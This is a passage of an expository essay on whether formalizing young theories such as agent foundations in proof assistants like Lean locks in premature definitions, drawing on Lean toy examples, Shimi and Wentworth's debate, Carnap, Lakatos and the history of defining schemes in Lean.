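# Locking in premature definitions when formalizing immature theories

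## What a proof assistant fixes, and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes definitions, statements and proofs in a special language, and the program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a short list of axioms. The first such programs date from around 1970. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known today.

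Most large projects have used proof assistants to formalize mathematics whose concepts had settled long before. In a young theory, the author has to commit to an exact definition because the program requires one, and later work then builds on it. How much harm or good that commitment does depends partly on what the program fixes, which is less than newcomers tend to expect.

### A certified theorem about agents

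Suppose someone wants a theory of agents and starts from the familiar economic idea that an agent takes the act it values most. In Lean, this might look as follows.

```lean
import Mathlib

structure Agent (Act : Type) where
  utility : Act → ℝ
  choice  : Act
  best    : ∀ x, utility x ≤ utility choice

theorem no_regret {Act : Type} (a : Agent Act) (x : Act) :
    ¬ a.utility a.choice < a.utility x :=
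  not_lt.mpr (a.best x)
```

The first line loads mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The next block defines an agent. Given a collection `Act` of possible acts, an agent consists of a utility function (a real number for each act), one chosen act, and a proof, `best`, that no act has a higher utility than the chosen one. The theorem `no_regret` states that the chosen act is never worse than any alternative `x`. Lean accepts its proof, which is the last line. The proof is trivial because `best` already contains the fact, and a mathlib lemma turns "at least as large" into "not smaller".

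Lean also accepts this:

```lean
theorem anything_goes {Act : Type} (x : Act) :
    ∃ a : Agent Act, a.choice = x :=
  ⟨⟨fun _ => 0, x, fun _ => le_refl _⟩, rfl⟩
```

The definition rules out no behaviour, because for any act `x` there is an agent that chooses it. The proof assigns utility zero to every act, which makes `x` as good as any other. A stone that lies still is therefore an agent, since lying still maximizes that utility function.

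Whether that is a fault depends on what the definition is for. An economist who treats utility as a way of recording choices may not mind, but someone who wanted to tell agents from stones has failed completely. Lean accepts both theorems, and nothing in its output bears on which of these two people is right. No proof checker can certify adequacy, meaning whether a definition captures the notion it was written for. A checker can supply evidence, and `anything_goes` is quite good evidence, but a person had to think of stating it and then decide that it counted against the definition.

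### What the check covers

In Lean, a small program called the kernel decides whether to accept each proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how the kernel works, explains that keeping it small lets people write proofs with elaborate tools they don't have to trust, because the kernel checks the output. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, describes increasingly strict further checks for people with more at stake. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, and a gap that the author filled with the placeholder `sorry` shows up as an extra one. In the strictest check, a separate tool compares the proved theorem with a statement the user wrote in advance. Even then, the user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the comparison tool, the sealed environment that the tool uses, and the absence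 of human error in the advance statement.

People can shrink most of this list with enough work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* mentions that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged all 175,187 modules of the proof compiling without an error, found that its main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and ran the whole proof through two independently written kernels, which both accepted it.

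A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof against four criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Programs settled three of them: the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly the statement that mathlib calls the Riemann hypothesis, and several checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The remaining criterion was that mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it. The statement's name is not evidence, because, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can write down a complicated statement, label it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it.

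Vetting worked there because number theorists have agreed for well over a century on what the conjecture means. Even a famous problem can lack such agreement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, the logic is impeccable, but mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

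The people who run large formal projects know this gap well. The liquid tensor experiment, finished in July 2022, was a project to check in Lean a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, which states that certain algebraic objects called Ext groups are zero. Commelin and Topaz (2023), who led the project, observe in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that an evil contributor could have defined Ext to be zero from the start, which would make the theorem true but worthless. Johan Commelin had made the same point in a 2022 talk, quoted in DeDeo's *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), and added that honest stupidity could have had the same effect. Reading every definition is not much of a remedy, since the final theorem rests on several thousand.

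So the team published a folder of small facts that the definitions ought to satisfy. One is the textbook result that the first Ext group of the integers modulo n with themselves is again the integers modulo n, which would be false for n above 1 if the formalized Ext were always zero. Commelin and Topaz describe such tests as inference to the best explanation, not proof: if the formal object behaves like Ext in every known case, it probably is Ext.

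### Mathematizing and formalizing

Commelin and Topaz distinguish three versions of a piece of mathematics: the mental model, the version on paper, and the digital version. Something can go wrong when the mental model is written down, and again when the paper version is formalized.

To mathematize a notion is to state it in ordinary mathematics, on paper. "An agent is a set of acts, a real-valued function on it, and an element where the function is largest" mathematizes the economist's idea. To formalize is to write definitions, statements and proofs in a language that a computer checks, as in the Lean code above. The stone counts as an agent because of the first step. It already satisfies the definition on paper, and the Lean code copies that definition faithfully.

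Many authors use "formalize" for both activities, and the habit is older than computers. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, quotes Kurt Gödel's 1931 remark that the systems of the day had "formalized" all methods of proof then in use, meaning that they had reduced them to a few axioms and rules of inference. Nobody could run those systems on a machine for another four decades. Researchers in AI alignment also often write that they have formalized a goal or an agent when they have written equations in a paper. The difference matters for lock-in because equations in a paper may shape how people think, but changing them does not stop anyone else's file from compiling.

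### What hangs on a definition

A library is a shared body of formal definitions and theorems that other work imports. The version of Mathlib that the Riemann hypothesis proof uses, for instance, has 8,322 compiled files. A dependent of a definition is anything that uses it, whether another definition, a theorem or an outside project. For example, `no_regret` is a dependent of `Agent`.

Later code can use the contents of a definition directly or rely only on its interface, the lemmas that state how the defined thing behaves. Commelin and Topaz call the separation between contents and interface an abstraction boundary. In the toy example, suppose someone rewrites the last line of the definition as `best : ∀ x, ¬ utility choice < utility x`, which is equivalent for real numbers. Both theorems above stop compiling because their proofs relied on the old wording, though each repair takes only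 a few keystrokes. A hundred later theorems that used `best` directly would all need attention, whereas any that cite only `no_regret` would need no repair, because its statement has not changed.

Programmers call this sort of rewriting a refactor. Commelin and Topaz use the word narrowly, for changes to the inside of a definition that leave its outward behaviour alone. Avigad also applies it to revising a library's concepts, and holds that even the most fundamental ones can change as long as someone is willing to fix everything that breaks downstream. That condition is the main point open to dispute. Commelin and Topaz stress that the proof assistant catches every error a refactor causes, but it does so only by detecting proofs that no longer go through. If a definition changes and the proof of a theorem that depends on it still compiles, there is no error message, even though the theorem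 now concerns different objects from the ones its author had in mind.

### Two kinds of equality

A seemingly harmless rewording can break a formalization partly because Lean distinguishes between kinds of equality that mathematicians normally treat as the same. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the computer can check that they are the same just by unfolding definitions, and propositionally equal if someone can prove that they are.

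The standard example, from *Equality*, a page of course notes at Imperial College London, concerns adding zero to a natural number x.

```lean
example (x : ℕ) : x + 0 = x := rfl
example (x : ℕ) : 0 + x = x := Nat.zero_add x
```

Lean's designers defined addition by recursion on the second number: x + 0 is x, and x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y. The equation x + 0 = x is therefore true by definition, and `rfl` (short for reflexivity) proves it by unfolding that definition. The equation 0 + x = x needs a proof by induction, which the library lemma `Nat.zero_add` supplies, because Lean can't fully unfold 0 + x without knowing whether x is zero or a successor. If the designers had chosen recursion on the first number, 0 + x = x would be true by definition and x + 0 = x would need induction. No mathematician would count the two definitions as different notions of addition.

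In practice, people care a great deal about whether an equality is definitional or propositional. The kernel checks definitional equalities automatically, whereas the user has to prove each propositional equality and then invoke it wherever it is needed. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) reports that people who write formal definitions make a deliberate effort to have trivial equalities hold by definition. They cannot always do this. In a graded ring, which is a ring cut into layers numbered by an index, if x, y and z are in layers i, j and k, then (xy)z is in layer (i + j) + k and x(yz) is in layer i + (j + k). Those two numbers are only propositionally equal, so with the obvious definition Lean rejects even the statement that multiplication is associative.

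A tutorial from Lovett Software observes that in a talk, a concept can have three definitions at once, as long as they are logically equivalent. In Lean, the author picks one. Code that depends on the definition can then come to rely on its accidental wording as well as its meaning, so some lock-in may have nothing to do with wrong ideas.

### Three kinds of revision

People who disagree about how easy it is to change a library's definitions are often thinking of different changes.

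An **equivalent redefinition** replaces a definition with another that provably picks out the same things. An example is changing which argument the definition of addition recurses on. Every theorem about addition stays true, and only proofs that relied on the old wording break. The change can still take a lot of work in a large library, but it doesn't require rethinking any mathematics.

A **generalization** covers the old cases and adds new ones. During the liquid tensor experiment, the team had a working definition of Ext for single objects, then found they needed it for complexes, which are sequences of objects with maps between them. Commelin and Topaz report that proofs that used only the interface should still work unchanged, and that failures are confined to constructions that depended on the old internals. A theorem that held for all the old cases may fail for some of the new ones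 and then need an extra hypothesis.

A **change of concept** is a new definition that disagrees with the old one about some cases, because the old one captured the wrong idea. Suppose our theorist decides that stones must not be agents, and tries this:

```lean
structure Agent' (Act : Type) where
  choice : (Act → ℝ) → Act
  best   : ∀ (u : Act → ℝ) (x : Act), u x ≤ u (choice u)
```

An agent is now a rule that, for any utility function, returns an act that maximizes it. This correctly excludes a stone that can lie still or roll, since it lies still even under a utility function that favours rolling. But `no_regret` is no longer a meaningful statement about these agents, because an agent no longer has a utility function of its own. And if there are infinitely many acts, nothing is an agent, since some utility functions on an infinite set have no maximum. The new definition probably has other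 faults too.

A disagreement about which cases a word covers doesn't always mean that the concept has changed in this sense. Commelin and Topaz mention that Hassler Whitney, in an older book on geometric integration, called a function smooth if it has one continuous derivative. Most authors today require derivatives of every order, so x|x| is smooth by Whitney's definition but not by theirs. Whitney had not misunderstood anything, and only the meaning of the word has changed. Imre Lakatos's dialogue *Proofs and Refutations*, which DeDeo brings up in this connection, better illustrates a change of concept. A class of students tries to prove a theorem, runs into counterexamples, and slowly discovers that the objects they have been arguing about are not quite what they thought.

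If a new definition is equivalent to the old one or generalizes it, the old theorems survive in some form, and the compile errors more or less list the necessary repairs. But a change of concept makes some old theorems false and leaves others true but no longer of interest, and the compile errors do not show which are which. A record of easy repairs after the first kind of change is therefore weak evidence about a theory whose central idea may be wrong.

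### Theories that have not settled

Researchers working on an immature theory do not yet agree on its basic concepts, and they lack undisputed results against which to test a new definition. Dovetail is a group working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Its short entry *Pre-paradigmatic* describes the field, in Thomas Kuhn's terms, as not yet having a paradigm, and gives this as the reason why so many of the group's problems consist in finding definitions. Commelin and Topaz could check their definition of Ext against a computation that every algebraist accepts. A definition of an agent can be checked against a stone, which most people would exclude, but they would not agree about thermostats, bacteria and corporations.

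Three notions from this area serve as test cases:

- Agency: what distinguishes a system that pursues goals from one that merely behaves in some way.
- Counterfactuals: what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, when the agent is itself a part of the world and may be a program whose output is already determined.
- Infra-Bayesian belief states: what an agent believes according to infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a belief is typically a whole set of probability distributions, or something more general, in place of a single one.

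People have defined all three mathematically more than once, and the definitions are not always compatible. The worry about formalizing these notions in Lean while they are still changing is lock-in, where a definition stays in use because replacing it takes too much work, although its users know or suspect that there is a better one. The hope is that people will find the faults in exact definitions sooner, while the definitions are still easy to replace, much as one line of proof was enough to show that the stone qualified.

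## The arguments for waiting and for formalizing early

People who advise waiting worry about at least four harms. Researchers may study the definition and forget the notion it was meant to capture. Theorems about the definition may make it look confirmed. So much later work may come to depend on the definition that no one is willing to change it. Newcomers, including AI systems, may learn it as the standard. The argument for each harm rests on its own premises, so someone can accept one and doubt the rest.

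### Studying the definition and losing the notion

Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) is partly an admission of Shimi's own mistakes in deconfusion, alignment researchers' term for making a muddled concept clear enough to reason with. Shimi, who came to it from theoretical computer science, describes how arguments about such concepts keep breaking down because people disagree about what the terms mean. Researchers with mathematical training are relieved to write down an equation, since anyone can check what follows from it, but they then explore the equation and forget to ask whether it fits the concept. Shimi uses "formalization" to mean expressing a concept in mathematics, not encoding it in a proof assistant.

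One of the exhibits is Shimi's own *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, an attempt to say, from behaviour alone, what it is for a program to pursue a goal. The program receives observations and returns actions in each of a finite set of environments. A goal picks out, for each environment, the states to reach. Every program reaches whatever states it reaches, so Shimi sets a limit on how complex a goal may be compared with the program. That rules out the goal of ending up wherever this program ends up. (The stone in the Lean example got in through a gap of much the same kind.) Each remaining goal then gets four numbers:

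- Complexity: the length of the shortest description of the goal, rescaled.
- Generalization: how often the program reaches the goal across environments and starting points, with a deduction for goals that random behaviour would soon reach too.
- Efficiency: the number of steps an optimal policy would need, compared with the number the program takes.
- Explainability: how closely the program's actions match those favoured by a learner trained to pursue that goal.

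Two of the formulas contain a parameter for which Shimi admitted having no principled value.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments. A sufficient statistic is a summary that leaves out nothing relevant, as the mean and variance of a sample do if the sample comes from a normal distribution. Shimi had argued that the numbers were relevant, but not that nothing else was. Wentworth also found a fault in the explainability formula, which depends on the values that the trained learner assigns to actions. Adding the same constant to all those values changes Shimi's number but not the learner's preferences. For example, suppose a measure divides the shortfall of the chosen action by the value of the best one. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the deviation is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value reduces it to 0.02.

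Wentworth's main concern was how Shimi had arrived at this formula. If several non-equivalent formulas all look like reasonable versions of an idea, at least one is wrong, and picking one by taste gives only a proxy. A proxy tracks the idea in ordinary cases but fails when something optimizes for the proxy. Shimi first replied that committing to a formula gave later discussion something concrete to work on, but came to agree with Wentworth after a private conversation. Shimi concluded that the arguments about a concept are like a set of equations, and that it is misleading to present one solution as *the* solution when the equations have many.

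The episode is better evidence for the attachment Shimi describes than for lock-in. Wentworth could find the fault because the formula was written down. The phrase "how well the goal explains the behaviour" has no constant that anyone could add, so it would not have exposed the problem. The formula also did not bind later researchers, who could move on without repairing a file. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead based their measure on a technique for inferring goals from observed behaviour, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) still finds problems in the assumptions behind current approaches.

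Most of Shimi's remedies involve postponing a definition or having several. Scott Garrabrant, also an alignment researcher, advised keeping ideas vague until they crystallize. Wentworth recommended defining a concept for one application at a time and then unifying the results, and did not expect a good definition from fewer than three applications. Shimi also suggests listing examples and non-examples, building toy models that contradict one another, and imagining that the formalization has failed and looking for where. Researchers from philosophy and most social sciences get the opposite advice, which is to make more mathematical models. The essay is therefore a warning to people whose training inclines them to use equations, and it gives no general reason to wait.

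### Theorems that look like confirmation

In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, a post that grew out of the exchange with Shimi, John Wentworth imagines a history in which a poor definition has good theorems. Engineers in the early twentieth century want to measure how much information one variable carries about another. The statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient. It is symmetric, equals zero when there is no information, and equals one only when either variable determines the other. The engineers use this measure to design a channel they believe is secure, in which the visible signal has zero correlation with the secret message, but the enemy is still able to read the messages.

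All three of Pearson's properties are theorems, and a proof assistant would verify them. But the engineers needed the converse of the first one, that zero correlation implies independence, and it is false. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The covariance is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero, yet Y reveals whether X is zero. Claude Shannon's mutual information detects this dependence. It is the average number of bits a sender saves in communicating X if the receiver already knows Y, and here it is log₂ 3 − 2/3, or about 0.92.

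This harm arises only if people count theorems without asking which of them would fail if the definition were wrong. The liquid tensor team did ask, and chose facts about Ext that would be false if someone had defined Ext as zero. In the story about Pearson, anyone who tried to prove in Lean that zero correlation means no information would have got stuck and probably found a counterexample within the hour, but someone would first have had to think of trying.

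A definition can also be exact and consistent but apply to almost nothing. Lipton (2010), in *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them*, calls a prime p special if p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. One of those three numbers is always a multiple of 3, so the only special prime is 3. Mathematicians could still prove any number of correct theorems about special primes. Lipton warns that people often read more into a definition than it justifies, and that definitions influence which theorems a field tries to prove. If both happen, a field may never prove the theorem that would have exposed the definition's flaw.

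### The price of change and the pull of a standard

In *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, Johannes Schmitt asked why the old definition couldn't be left in place and the new one added beside it. Schmitt recalled hearing of an established mathlib definition that proved awkward to work with. When the maintainers changed it, many things broke at once, though each was simple to repair. Oliver Nash replied that parallel definitions scale badly. If a lemma has five assumptions and users can write each in two equivalent ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 versions of the lemma, and a user who needs a particular one has about a 3% chance of finding it in the library.

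Johan Commelin answered that pushing such changes through at once had served mathlib well in its early days because it kept the library coherent, but that maintainers might have to keep both definitions more often as the library grows. This comes close to a prediction of lock-in from someone who works on the library, although it concerns equivalent definitions, where lemmas can translate between old and new. Chow warned in the same thread that using several definitions that disagree could cause subtle errors. A theory whose central idea has changed would have old and new definitions that disagree.

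Gusakov and colleagues observe that people generally take a definition's presence in mathlib as a sign that it is good. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, wrote in the thread that mathlib should become a canonical source for every mathematical definition in use. James Hanson called the idea ridiculous, partly because mathematical concepts can go decades without settling into one form. He also objected that Lean's technical requirements affect definitions. In mathlib, for instance, 1/0 equals 0, and groups written with a plus sign are formally distinct from groups written with a multiplication sign. Avigad expects formal libraries to standardize definitions much as LaTeX standardized notation, but cautions that too much uniformity may not be good.

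AI systems that write Lean have the same reasons as newcomers to follow the library's definitions, and perhaps stronger ones, since they can learn from its text and their output has to compile against it. This is worrying only if a definition is bad, since sharing good definitions is most of the reason to have a library.

### From paper to Lean

The attachment Shimi describes would probably also occur with a proof assistant. Equations were attractive because they were reassuring, and a proof checker is even more so. People may come to trust their definitions because of it, even though it verifies only the proofs. But Shimi's trap begins with a rush to write something down, and writing Lean is slow. It is unclear whether the extra work makes people more careful or more attached.

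*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* also warns against judging a definition by the standards of mathematics, a danger that probably gets worse in Lean. Shimi thinks a definition meant to clear up a confusion rarely needs to be elegant or as general as possible, and that accuracy should take priority when it conflicts with elegance. Gusakov and colleagues advise people who build libraries to think about generalizations from the beginning because it saves refactoring later. That is sensible for graphs, which are well understood, but for agency it could mean spending months extending a wrong idea to infinite cases.

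Changing a formalized definition can stop the work that depends on it from compiling, a problem that papers don't have. But old definitions also persist in papers, because people rarely go back to correct them.

Several of Shimi's remedies also work inside a proof assistant. A list of examples and non-examples can become a file of small test theorems, and contradictory toy models can sit in separate files that share nothing. Wentworth's three applications could be three small projects. If lock-in comes from other work that depends on a definition, someone can write the definition in Lean and avoid lock-in by keeping the definition out of shared libraries for a while.

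### Contradictions that vague notions hide

One argument for starting early is that people can reason with a vague notion for years without noticing that it contradicts itself. Two rules about evidence, for example, sound harmless:

1. If H implies E, then E supports H.
2. If E supports H, then E supports whatever follows from H.

For any two statements E and H, the conjunction "E and H" implies E, so by the first rule E supports the conjunction. The conjunction also implies H, so by the second rule E supports H. Every statement therefore supports every other. This is a short version of a result that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945.

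Rudolf Carnap resolved the problem by separating two notions of confirmation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes. E absolutely confirms H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), exceeds some threshold, and incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H). If H implies E, then P(H | E) = P(H)/P(E), which exceeds P(H) as long as P(H) is above zero and P(E) is below one. So the first rule holds for incremental confirmation. The second holds for absolute confirmation, because a consequence of H is at least as probable as H. Neither notion obeys both rules. For example, learning that a die came up even doubles the probability that "the die came up even and the moon is made of cheese", but doesn't change the probability that the moon is made of cheese.

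Carnap did not need a proof assistant for this, but he admitted in the preface to the second edition of his book on probability that parts of the first edition had confused the two notions. A proof assistant would have helped there, because once a file contains both definitions, a proof that treats one notion as the other does not compile.

Carnap called this sort of work explication: replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He judged the replacement by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

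- Similarity: it should serve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose at hand.
- Exactness: it should belong to a clear and precise language.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state laws and to make connections with established theories.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on the rest, the simplest wins.

Carnap's criteria for explicating a concept can conflict. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, and Carnap approved of the biologists who stopped doing so, because their concept of fish was more fruitful, though less similar to the everyday one. A proof assistant guarantees a good deal of exactness, but it doesn't guarantee that a definition meets the other criteria. People can find out whether a concept is fruitful only by using it, which is a reason to formalize early. But Carnap also wanted people to first clarify a concept's intended use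 with examples and informal explanation, and he saw no need to explicate a concept until some purpose required it.

Carnap and Wentworth disagree about what a definition is for, which affects how bad an early one can be. Wentworth thinks good arguments should narrow the candidates until the formula matches the intuitive concept. Carnap thinks replacements for a concept can be more or less useful but not correct, and that several can coexist for different purposes. On his view, a first definition of agency is more likely to be a tool that somebody will later replace than a mistake. That tolerance is harder to maintain in a library, for the reasons Nash gave. Peter Strawson objected to explication itself, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from imprecise language, so making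 the language precise removes them. A theorem about formally defined agents is open to Strawson's objection, and anyone defending it with Carnap's reply would have to make the case separately for each concept.

### Definitions that come out of proofs

Gusakov and colleagues give advice that seems to support both formalizing early and waiting. They say authors should pick a definition and "get the ball rolling", because it is hard to see which properties it needs without experimenting. They also say authors should avoid "prematurely committing" and write expecting to refactor often. In their account, mathlib's early definitions of a graph were a necessary step towards a better one. The advice is consistent if authors become committed to a definition when others build on it, rather than when they write it. However, most of the trouble they describe concerns ease of use in Lean, since the concept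 of a graph is already settled.

Avigad makes a similar observation about concepts. Limits come in many kinds: at a point, from one side, at infinity, along a sequence. Formalizing each kind separately requires many nearly identical theorems, while the concept of a filter covers them all. Avigad acknowledges that mathematicians had known about filters since Bourbaki. Formalizing therefore showed how useful an existing idea was, which is a weaker result than discovering that a concept was wrong.

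For that, the classic account is the classroom dialogue in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), whose footnotes give the real history. The class has noticed that for regular polyhedra V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof for all polyhedra, based on one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat. F has gone down by one, so we need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
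2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, and again the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil then produces a cube with a cubic hollow inside it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, protests that this is not a polyhedron. The class has not yet defined the term, so a third pupil defines a polyhedron as a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, which admits the hollow cube. Delta counters that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra. The first pupil answers with two tetrahedra joined along an edge (6 − 11 + 8 = 3) and two joined at a vertex (7 − 12 + 8 = 3).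 Delta then requires that exactly two polygons meet at every edge, and that one can travel from the inside of any polygon to the inside of any other without passing through a vertex. A classmate sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2.

Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. The historical dispute lasted most of a century. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals, and Ernest de Jonquières was still arguing in 1890 that it did not count. August Möbius introduced Delta's last definition in 1865 to exclude the twin tetrahedra. Lakatos complains that some modern textbooks repeat this definition without the history that explains it, so newcomers were learning unexplained definitions as the standard long before libraries of formal proofs existed.

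The better response is to ask which step of the proof fails. The hollow cube fails at the first step, because it still can't be stretched flat after losing a face. As Gregory Currie explains in an article on Lakatos, the hidden assumption then becomes a condition of the theorem, which now covers polyhedra that can be stretched flat. That condition is a new concept that came out of the proof. According to a passage quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), mathematicians next look for the concept in proofs of other theorems, and if it turns up there, it may be of basic importance. This is a stricter test than counting theorems, because nobody designed those other proofs around the concept. The same blog post expresses doubt that all concepts develop this way, and gives its contributors' own discussions of generalized smooth spaces as an exception.

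Both camps can cite Lakatos. If attempts at proof reveal the right concept, waiting for the concept to settle before proving anything is backwards. A proof assistant would also have exposed a gap in Cauchy's proof, which assumed that the triangles could always be removed in a suitable order. Lakatos's class refutes two versions of that step and is left with a third that only asserts that such an order exists, which Lean would not have accepted without a proof.

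But the classroom proof is a thought experiment with rubber sheets, and it was useful before anyone had an exact definition of a polyhedron. Lakatos was attacking the view that mathematics is nothing more than its formal systems, a view he thought could not explain how concepts grow. Lean does allow a sketch, in which an author states the three steps as lemmas and leaves their proofs blank with `sorry`, but the author would have to define a polyhedron first. Replacing that definition is easy when the sketch has only three lemmas, which suggests that the danger depends less on when people start formalizing than on how much they finish before they revise.

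### A list of everything that breaks

The remaining argument for formalizing early is that a proof assistant makes revision orderly. Avigad compares it to a word processor. The author changes a definition or drops a hypothesis, sees which proofs fail, and steps through them. Avigad quotes an example from Riccardo Brasca, a mathlib contributor. After someone proved a theorem without an assumption called separability, a program flagged every later theorem that no longer needed the assumption. Brasca contrasts this with an old paper that excludes the prime 2. Someone may remove the exclusion fifty years later, but nobody can go through all the papers that relied on the original and generalize them by hand. On this argument, the paper literature locks in early choices, rather than the proof assistant, because readers of a paper cannot see which later results depend on it.

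Brasca's case is a generalization, and this works best for generalizations. When the concept itself changes, the list of errors can even mislead, because the quickest way to shorten it is to adjust the new definition until the old theorems hold again, as Delta did by hand. A definition reached this way is easy to revise but still wrong, so a library could escape lock-in and still contain definitions chosen to preserve favoured theorems.

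### What each side predicts

How long a definition lasts and how often it is rewritten are weak evidence for either side. A definition that has lasted ten years may be locked in or may be right, and only evidence that its users knew of a better one points to lock-in. Frequent rewriting shows that people were able to revise, but not that formalizing revealed the faults sooner than working on paper would have. The two sides disagree most about changes to the concept itself, since even a firm believer in waiting can accept that a small team will manage to replace a definition with an equivalent one.

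| Where to look | If waiting is wiser | If starting early is wiser |
|---|---|---|
| Young formal projects | Teams keep their first definitions and work around known faults | Teams replace their first definitions soon, because failed proofs show what is wrong |
| Definitions with many dependents | Repairs grow with the library until maintainers put off changes or keep rival versions | Good interfaces keep repairs routine, even for basic definitions |
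| Formalizations of unsettled theories | Checkers catch gaps in proofs and leave wrong concepts in place | Formalizers find faults in definitions that readers of the papers had missed |
| Theories that exist only on paper | Researchers drop bad definitions quickly and at little cost | Faults go unnoticed, and nobody knows which old theorems survive a change |
| AI systems that write proofs | They copy the library's definitions and patch proofs without asking what the theorems now mean | They make repairs so cheap that dependents no longer protect a bad definition |

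## Definitions rebuilt while a project was young

Schemes are the basic spaces of modern algebraic geometry. A group around Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London defined them in Lean three times between late 2017 and 2020, and *Schemes in Lean* (Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) explains what went wrong. The first version came out of evening meetings where undergraduates learned to use Lean. Two of the three people who wrote it, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, were in their first year. They had nothing to copy, because nobody had yet defined schemes in any proof assistant.

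### What a scheme is

The continuous real-valued functions on a space form a ring, since one can add and multiply them. Around 1960 Alexander Grothendieck went in the other direction, starting with any commutative ring R and building a space, Spec R, on which the elements of R behave like functions. Its points are the prime ideals of R. For the integers ℤ, there is one point for each prime number and one for the zero ideal. An integer counts as zero at the point p if p divides it, so 6 is zero only at the points 2 and 3.

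The function 1/f is defined wherever f is not zero. Mathematicians write D(f) for that region and R[1/f] for the ring of fractions r/fⁿ, which serve as the functions on it. Allowing new denominators is called localization. More generally, R[1/S] allows denominators from any set S that contains 1 and is closed under multiplication.

A presheaf of rings assigns a ring of functions to every open region, with maps that restrict functions to smaller regions. It is a sheaf if functions that agree wherever their regions overlap always glue into exactly one function on the union. For a ring R, the space Spec R with its sheaf of rings is an affine scheme. A scheme is a space with a sheaf of rings, covered by open pieces that are each isomorphic to an affine scheme.

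### The first definition and its test

Lau built R[1/S] the way textbooks do, from pairs (r, s), treating two pairs as equal if they represent the same fraction. The first difficulty was that a region can have several names. For example, D(6) and D(12) are the same region of Spec ℤ because 6 and 12 have the same prime factors. Mathematicians usually take R[1/f] as the ring of functions on a region for any f that defines it, on the grounds that the resulting rings are "canonically" isomorphic. Buzzard and colleagues found no definition of that word in Grothendieck's work or in the Stacks Project, the online textbook they were following. In Lean, ℤ[1/6] and ℤ[1/12] are different rings, since one is built from powers of 6 and the other from powers of 12.

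Reid Barton, another Lean user, suggested allowing division by every element that is nonzero throughout the region. For D(6), those are the integers with no prime factors other than 2 and 3. The result no longer depends on how the region is named.

The team could then define a scheme. To their amusement, this required only a presheaf on Spec R, so the definition compiled before anyone had proved in Lean that functions on Spec R glue. Sceptical computer scientists in the Lean community pointed out that an untested definition might contain an error, and asked for a theorem. The team chose the theorem that an affine scheme is a scheme. Proving it requires showing that the presheaf on Spec R is a sheaf, although the statement sounds empty.

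This test was reasonable, but it could miss a wrong definition. If the team had mistakenly attached the zero ring, whose only element is 0, to every region of every Spec R, affine schemes would still have been schemes, because zero functions always glue, and Lean would have accepted the proof. The liquid tensor team worried about the same mistake with Ext. A sharper test is whether the functions on the whole of Spec R are exactly the elements of R. The second version of the definition would also have exposed the error, because it requires the functions near each point to form a ring with exactly one maximal ideal, and the zero ring has none.

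### One line of the textbook

The Stacks Project's proof that functions glue on D(f) has two steps. First, D(f) has the same shape as Spec R[1/f], so it is enough to prove gluing on all of Spec R for any ring R. Second, a lemma about rings shows that if the regions D(g₁), …, D(gₙ) cover Spec R, then elements of R[1/g₁], …, R[1/gₙ] that agree on the overlaps come from exactly one element of R.

After Hughes proved the lemma, the team applied it with R[1/f] in place of R. This gave a statement about rings of the form R[1/f][1/g], formed by allowing division first by f and then by g. They needed the same statement about R[1/fg], formed by allowing division by the product fg in a single step.

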